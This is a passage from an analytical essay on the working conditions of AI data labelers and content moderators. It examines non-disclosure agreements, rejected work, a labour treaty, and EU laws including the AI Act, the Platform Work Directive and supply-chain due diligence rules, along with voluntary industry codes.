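Telus makes all its moderators sign a non-disclosure agreement. Members of one German focus group said they could tell friends and family only that they made "decisions before content reaches users", or were "the online garbage men". The agreements add to moderators' isolation and make it risky to compare conditions or complain in public, as the moderator who spoke at the Bundestag learned.

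It is less clear how common these agreements are on platforms. EnCOre's summary calls them uncommon among the survey respondents and ubiquitous in outsourcing companies, but its chapter on the focus groups calls them very common on platforms too. Both could be true, because the two groups did different work. The survey respondents mostly described academic questionnaires on Prolific, and very few mentioned such an agreement when describing their last task. The focus group finding comes from seven people in Spain and Britain who used a wider range of platforms. Neither group is large or varied enough to give a general rate.

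Salim Wagner and colleagues want to limit secrecy agreements that stop workers from communicating about their work or organizing, but they do not ask for a ban. Clients have some good reasons for secrecy, since moderators see users' private messages and labelers may handle unreleased products. A narrower agreement could keep these confidential and still let a worker talk to a therapist about what she saw, or to a colleague about her wages.

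De Stefano describes no provision in the treaty that limits non-disclosure agreements. Workers could argue that Article 3, which protects freedom of association, overrides an agreement that prevents them from organizing. But Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. De Stefano argues that platforms can't use this protection to withhold what workers or labor inspectors need to know. That reading would help workers get information from a company, but it wouldn't clearly allow them to talk about what they already know.

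Data protection law may give workers a partial way around the secrecy. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* analyzes employment contracts that came to light through the right of access in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which obliges companies to disclose the personal data they hold about someone. Article 16 of the treaty contains a similar right for platform workers. That right could help them document their conditions, but it wouldn't release them from a promise to keep quiet.

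### Rejected tasks and work histories

A worker in one of the Spanish focus groups was disqualified halfway through a task. At other times her work was rejected because she had answered too quickly. She got no money for the time and no explanation. Workers in Britain had also lost payments over supposed mistakes, and found it nearly impossible to object because the platforms gave them no way to reach the client.

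Under Article 15 of the treaty, workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their working arrangements or access to work. They can also ask for a review when an automated decision withholds money they are owed or closes their account, and the platform must provide "appropriate human involvement". De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to look at the facts and reverse the decision. Bot Populi warns that, on a narrow interpretation, a person could simply approve the algorithm's decision without examining it.

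Data workers may face two further problems. The article covers decisions generated by an automated system, but on many platforms clients reject the work themselves. It also covers only money that is "due", which the treaty defines partly by the contract. A platform whose terms set no pay for rejected work could argue that it owes nothing and has nothing to review. Salim Wagner and colleagues wanted the review to cover partly finished work and the ownership of outputs, neither of which the article mentions. Their proposal would deal with clients that refuse to pay for labels and then use them anyway.

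Miceli and colleagues' last proposal is a work history that workers can take from one platform to another. Each platform has its own entry tests and ratings, and workers usually can't transfer their results. They give this as a reason why most respondents had used only Prolific. Someone with two thousand approved tasks starts again as a beginner on the next site, which makes it harder to leave a platform that treats her badly. A transferable history would let her prove her experience, and it might also support the Telus works council's claim that data work is skilled. But unfair rejections could also carry over and harm her, so the history would work best with a proper right of review.

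As Bot Populi points out, the treaty gives workers no right to data portability. They can request their personal data and have it corrected, but other platforms don't have to accept it. The ILO also planned a non-binding recommendation with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time to finish it, according to Human Rights Watch. If negotiators return to it, they could still add guidance on work histories, non-disclosure agreements and what time workers should be paid for.

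## Her criticism of EU law and the case for supply-chain responsibility

The European Union adopted two laws in 2024 that might have helped data workers. The AI Act regulates AI systems on the EU market, and the Platform Work Directive regulates work that people get through apps and websites. Miceli and five colleagues argue in their European report that neither law holds AI companies accountable for the social conditions in which people label, filter and enrich the companies' data. They made this claim in April 2024, before the EU had formally adopted either law, so it needs checking against the final texts.

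### What the AI Act asks about labeling

The AI Act puts many of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI hiring tools. If an outsourcing company in Germany used such a tool to choose content moderators, the applicants would have some protection as people subject to AI. Once they start work, they may spend their days producing data for another company's AI, and the act protects them much less in that role.

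Article 10, which Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* quotes, comes closest. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training data, including annotation and labeling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. Providers must also keep technical documentation. The act's *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires this to cover details such as the origin of the data, how the provider obtained and selected them, and the "labelling procedures". It doesn't require providers to state who did the labeling, what they earned or what they had to look at. Under a rule like this, the client in the car-damage job could have described every category and every quality check without mentioning that the company in Sofia paid its freelancers by the picture.

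The report's claim therefore holds for high-risk systems, though the models behind chatbots come under separate rules. If Miceli is right that working conditions affect the data, the law may indirectly benefit labelers, because a provider accountable for its labels has a reason to care about the conditions they work in. But the provider could instead pay for a second check of the labels and leave those conditions unchanged.

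According to Humans in the Loop, a labeling company, the data rules won't apply to the systems on the act's Annex III list, which includes hiring tools, until December 2, 2027. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the act, Article 2(11) lets EU countries pass laws that are more favorable to workers. But it refers to employers' use of AI, so it too concerns the people AI is used on.

### Whom the Platform Work Directive reaches

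The Platform Work Directive is more useful, at least to microworkers in Europe. Many platforms treat their workers as freelancers, who have no right to the minimum wage or paid sick leave. Under the directive, if the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. *Zero for 27* (2026), a post by Philipp Dunkel on the blog Thoughts of European, calls this presumption the directive's centerpiece. EU governments adopted the directive in October 2024 after nearly three years of negotiations, with only Germany abstaining.

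Two court rulings from 2022, which Miceli and colleagues mention, show how uncertain microworkers' status can be. France's highest court cleared Clic and Walk, a platform with as many as 700,000 microworkers, of concealing employment. In Brazil, a São Paulo labor court ordered the company Ixia to reclassify its users as employees. The French case was criminal, so a presumption of employment in labor law might not have changed the outcome. Such a presumption could matter a great deal when a worker brings her own claim, because the platform has the records that show who controls the work.

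A platform that checks every answer against the client's and bans people for poor scores seems to exercise a lot of control, so its regular workers would have a reasonable case for employee status. Someone who answers ten questionnaires a month has a weaker case and less to gain from it. The directive also gives platform workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

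This does little for the moderators at Telus in Essen. They already have an employer, so the presumption of employment doesn't help them, and the directive's rules on algorithms apply only to platform work. The directive also doesn't help a Venezuelan who labels street scenes for a German carmaker, because she works outside the EU.

The presumption also makes the platform responsible rather than the client, and it may be hard to tell which company is the platform in a long chain of sites and contractors. German food delivery already has a similar problem with subcontractors. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support a proposal from the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, to make delivery platforms employ their riders directly. Such a rule would be harder to write for data work, since a client may need labelers for only a week.

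Only four EU countries, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, wrote the directive into national law by the December 2, 2026 deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, which summarizes an EUobserver survey. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries that had finished and expected few more to do so in time. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions also warn that some countries plan to weaken their existing labor laws.

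Of the nine countries where EnCOre surveyed microworkers, only Italy met the deadline. In Germany, the Bundesrat was still asking the government for a draft bill that autumn.

### Data workers at the European Parliament

While governments were still negotiating the directive, EnCOre took data workers to the Parliament. On February 22, 2024, three representatives spoke at the Transnational Forum on Alternatives to Uberization, a meeting of platform workers' unions, advocacy groups and politicians. They argued that microworkers are platform workers too and lawmakers should take account of their particular needs. Debates about platform work had mostly concerned drivers and couriers. EnCOre's participants didn't feel represented in these debates because they considered their main problem psychological rather than physical.

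The focus groups had chosen the representatives and discussed what to ask for. They wanted higher pay, direct contact with clients and platforms, and a way to challenge withheld payments. They also wanted platforms to tell workers what might happen to personal data such as selfies, which companies may use to train AI.

In *AI Workers Go To Brussels* (2024), Casilli called the February event "a key turning point" in the directive's adoption. Télécom Paris' *(Un)Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeats the claim, but Casilli works at that university and co-organized the event. Neither text names a government or a member of Parliament who changed position because of it. It is easier to believe the EnCOre report's more modest claim that people at the forum expressed solidarity and added the microworkers' demands to their later campaigning.

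Casilli wrote this in an announcement for a second event, on November 21, 2024, which he organized with Miceli and Leïla Chaibi, a member of Parliament from The Left. A delegation of workers and organizers from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States were due to describe their experiences and discuss how to improve their conditions. By then the EU had adopted both laws. The invitation brought workers from Colombia and Syria, whom the Platform Work Directive cannot protect, before the politicians who had passed it.

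A year later, EDRi's *Artificial intelligence is not as artificial as you might think* (2025), by the German group SUPERRR Lab, listed what data workers' organizations were fighting for. They wanted fair wages and social protection, mental health support, clear terms and freedom to organize. They also wanted technology companies to take responsibility for the safety and well-being of their data workers, even though another company usually employs them.

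### Whether an AI law should protect workers at all

A defender of the AI Act could reply that Miceli and colleagues are criticizing it for omitting protections that belong in another law. The act is largely a product-safety law. An official who knows how to test whether a hiring tool discriminates may know nothing about night shifts or unpaid training, and countries already have labor inspectors for those issues.

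The best version of this argument comes from Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a legal commentary that favors more protection for workers. It argues that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law both grew out of consumer protection, and that only labor law can protect workers properly. It criticizes the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission's proposed amendments to relax both laws for the sake of competitiveness. One amendment would replace companies' duty to teach their staff about AI with general encouragement from governments. If protections for workers are part of a technology law, a government that wants to help the AI industry can weaken them along with the rest of the law.

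This is persuasive for workers inside the EU. In December 2025 the Parliament asked the Commission for a law on algorithmic management, meaning software that monitors workers or makes decisions about them. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) bases the request partly on the EU's powers over working conditions. The law would apply to every worker and employer in the EU, including people who work through an intermediary. If software at Telus checks whether moderators meet their targets, such a law could entitle the moderators to an explanation and require Telus to consult their representatives before changing the system.

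That argument is much less persuasive for moderators in Nairobi, because European labor law doesn't apply there, although the AI they help to make is sold in Europe. Kenya could tighten its own law, but according to Context's *Q&A* with Mark Graham, the director of Fairwork, governments in that position hesitate because the work can easily move to another country and no politician wants to lose the jobs. The University of Essex's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Observatory for the World of Work* also describes labor law as insufficient on its own, because people encounter technology as workers, consumers and citizens at once.

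Miceli doesn't seem to object to using labor law where it can help, since her 2026 proposals for Convention No. 193 were for a labor treaty. The remedy in the EnCOre report is a law that makes large companies answer for their suppliers, rather than a new chapter in the AI Act.

### How due diligence would work

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in June 2024, requires large companies to identify and address human rights abuses in their own operations, their subsidiaries and what the European Commission calls their chains of activities. Miceli and colleagues hoped that companies would systematically try to find and reduce the risks to the people involved, including those of poorly paid microwork, before selling AI made with human labor.

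Suppose a European carmaker buys driving software from a supplier, which sends street scenes to a platform, which passes them to workers in Venezuela. Under the amended directive, the carmaker starts with what Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I* describes as a scoping exercise, looking for the parts of the chain where serious harm is most likely. It then decides which to deal with first. If labeling is one of them, the carmaker has to act. It would probably press the software supplier to include terms on pay and safety in its contract with the platform, then check whether the platform kept to them. The directive also requires a complaints procedure, so a worker might be able to report unpaid tasks to the carmaker, even if nobody had told her its name.

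This could help with the problem the Nairobi moderators faced when Meta moved its contract, because a client with a due diligence duty would have that duty wherever it sent the work. Graham called the directive the "last best hope" for decent standards in these supply chains, because he expected neither China nor the United States to enforce any.

He also predicted that big American technology companies would fight it, and the EU has since narrowed the law considerably. The directive used to apply to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover of €450 million. According to the law firm Noerr, it now applies only to those with at least 5,000 employees and a turnover of €1.5 billion, and to non-EU companies only if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre says that this removed 70 percent of the companies, and cites the Dutch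 research organization SOMO, which counted 2,907 that remain. DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* reports that the amendments took effect on March 18, 2026. Countries now have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

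The largest client companies should still fall under the law. Meta and Google almost certainly sell enough in the EU to be covered. Whether newer AI companies are covered depends on their European sales, and many startups that buy labels will be far too small. Outsourcing companies and platforms will often be too small as well, so the duty usually has to start with the client. It could still affect a small AI company indirectly, if a large company buys its product and has to examine how that product was made.

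The Commission had proposed that companies look only at their direct business partners, which would have been worse for data workers because the carmaker could have stopped at its software supplier. The final version still covers the whole chain, so the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre calls the law a landmark for very large companies despite a "massive rollback".

Allowing companies to rely on information that is reasonably available to them may be a more serious weakness for data work. Non-disclosure agreements and layers of contractors hide much of what happens in data work, so a company could complete its scoping exercise without noticing the labelers. CMS's *Final adoption of Omnibus I Directive simplifying CSRD and CSDDD* (2026) also mentions special treatment for business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees. If companies ask these partners fewer questions, they will learn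 little about a firm as small as the one in Sofia.

### Transparency about who makes the data

Many European companies probably don't know that they depend on data workers. The EnCOre report cites a 2021 survey of 3,323 small and medium-sized businesses in France and 786 in Germany. Fewer than one in five of the French businesses and about one in ten of the German ones used microwork platforms. But the survey counted only direct use, and many businesses buy AI or digital services from suppliers that don't mention the data workers involved.

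Miceli's case for transparency goes back to the lack of records she found in Buenos Aires and Sofia. She later worked with data workers at companies in both countries on ways to document how people produce a dataset, as well as what the finished dataset contains. Workers could also use such a record, for example to find out what their labels are for or to show that an instruction was unclear. Ali, who ran the car-damage job without knowing its purpose, could have looked it up there.

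The AI Act's documentation rules already cover labeling procedures. If they also required the outsourcing company's name, the country and the rates of pay, regulators could see the terms of the work too. A company would then have trouble claiming that it had no information for its due diligence. Publishing suppliers' names would also help unions, since moderators in two countries could discover that they work for the same client. Clients would object that this exposes trade secrets, which is a fair concern about unreleased products but a much weaker one about wages.

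Data protection law offers another route to supply-chain responsibility. Labelers often handle personal data, as when Venezuelan workers annotated pictures that robot vacuum cleaners had taken inside people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. France's data protection authority treats annotating personal data as a form of processing, so people can ask whether a company has used their data in this way. Le Bonniec (2024), who co-wrote the EnCOre report with Miceli, proposes in *Another Path for AI Regulation* that unions and consumer organizations jointly use these rights.

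Data protection regulators have some power over AI companies. In 2023 OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy for a month after the Italian authority objected to how it used personal data. But a complaint about the use of someone's photograph doesn't reveal how much the person who labeled it earned. The Digital Omnibus could also weaken regulators' power. As Wolters Kluwer explains, the Commission proposed that information should not count as personal data for a company that can't itself identify the person, and AI developers could often claim that they can't.

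### Voluntary codes

Miceli and colleagues describe three examples of companies and organizations writing their own rules. Appen, an Australian platform with more than a million microworkers, promises at least the minimum wage, but its website gives little detail about how it puts this into practice. A group of German platforms, including Clickworker, has a more precise ten-point code. The Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, has five principles for companies that order data work, and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind says it has built them into its operations.

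The EnCOre report acknowledges that these codes have merits but considers them too weak. Nobody systematically checks whether they work, and they reach very few microworkers. They apply mainly to simple platforms that connect clients with workers, and much less to the long chains of contractors where responsibility is hardest to trace. A company can also drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive.

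There is still a reasonable case for these codes. A code can apply in Venezuela or Kenya as easily as in Germany, and companies can adopt one now instead of waiting until 2029. Codes can also cover details that general laws miss. The German code lets workers redo a task after a mistake, which would have helped the people in Spain and Britain who lost pay over rejected work.

The amended due diligence directive may make these codes more important. According to CMS, it recognizes industry and multi-stakeholder schemes as a legitimate source of support for companies that have to comply. A carmaker could use a good scheme to learn what decent piece rates or safe moderation shifts look like, which the directive is too general to specify. But if the scheme is weak, the carmaker could cite its membership and investigate no further. To prevent that, someone independent of the companies would have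 to ask the workers whether the promises are being kept.
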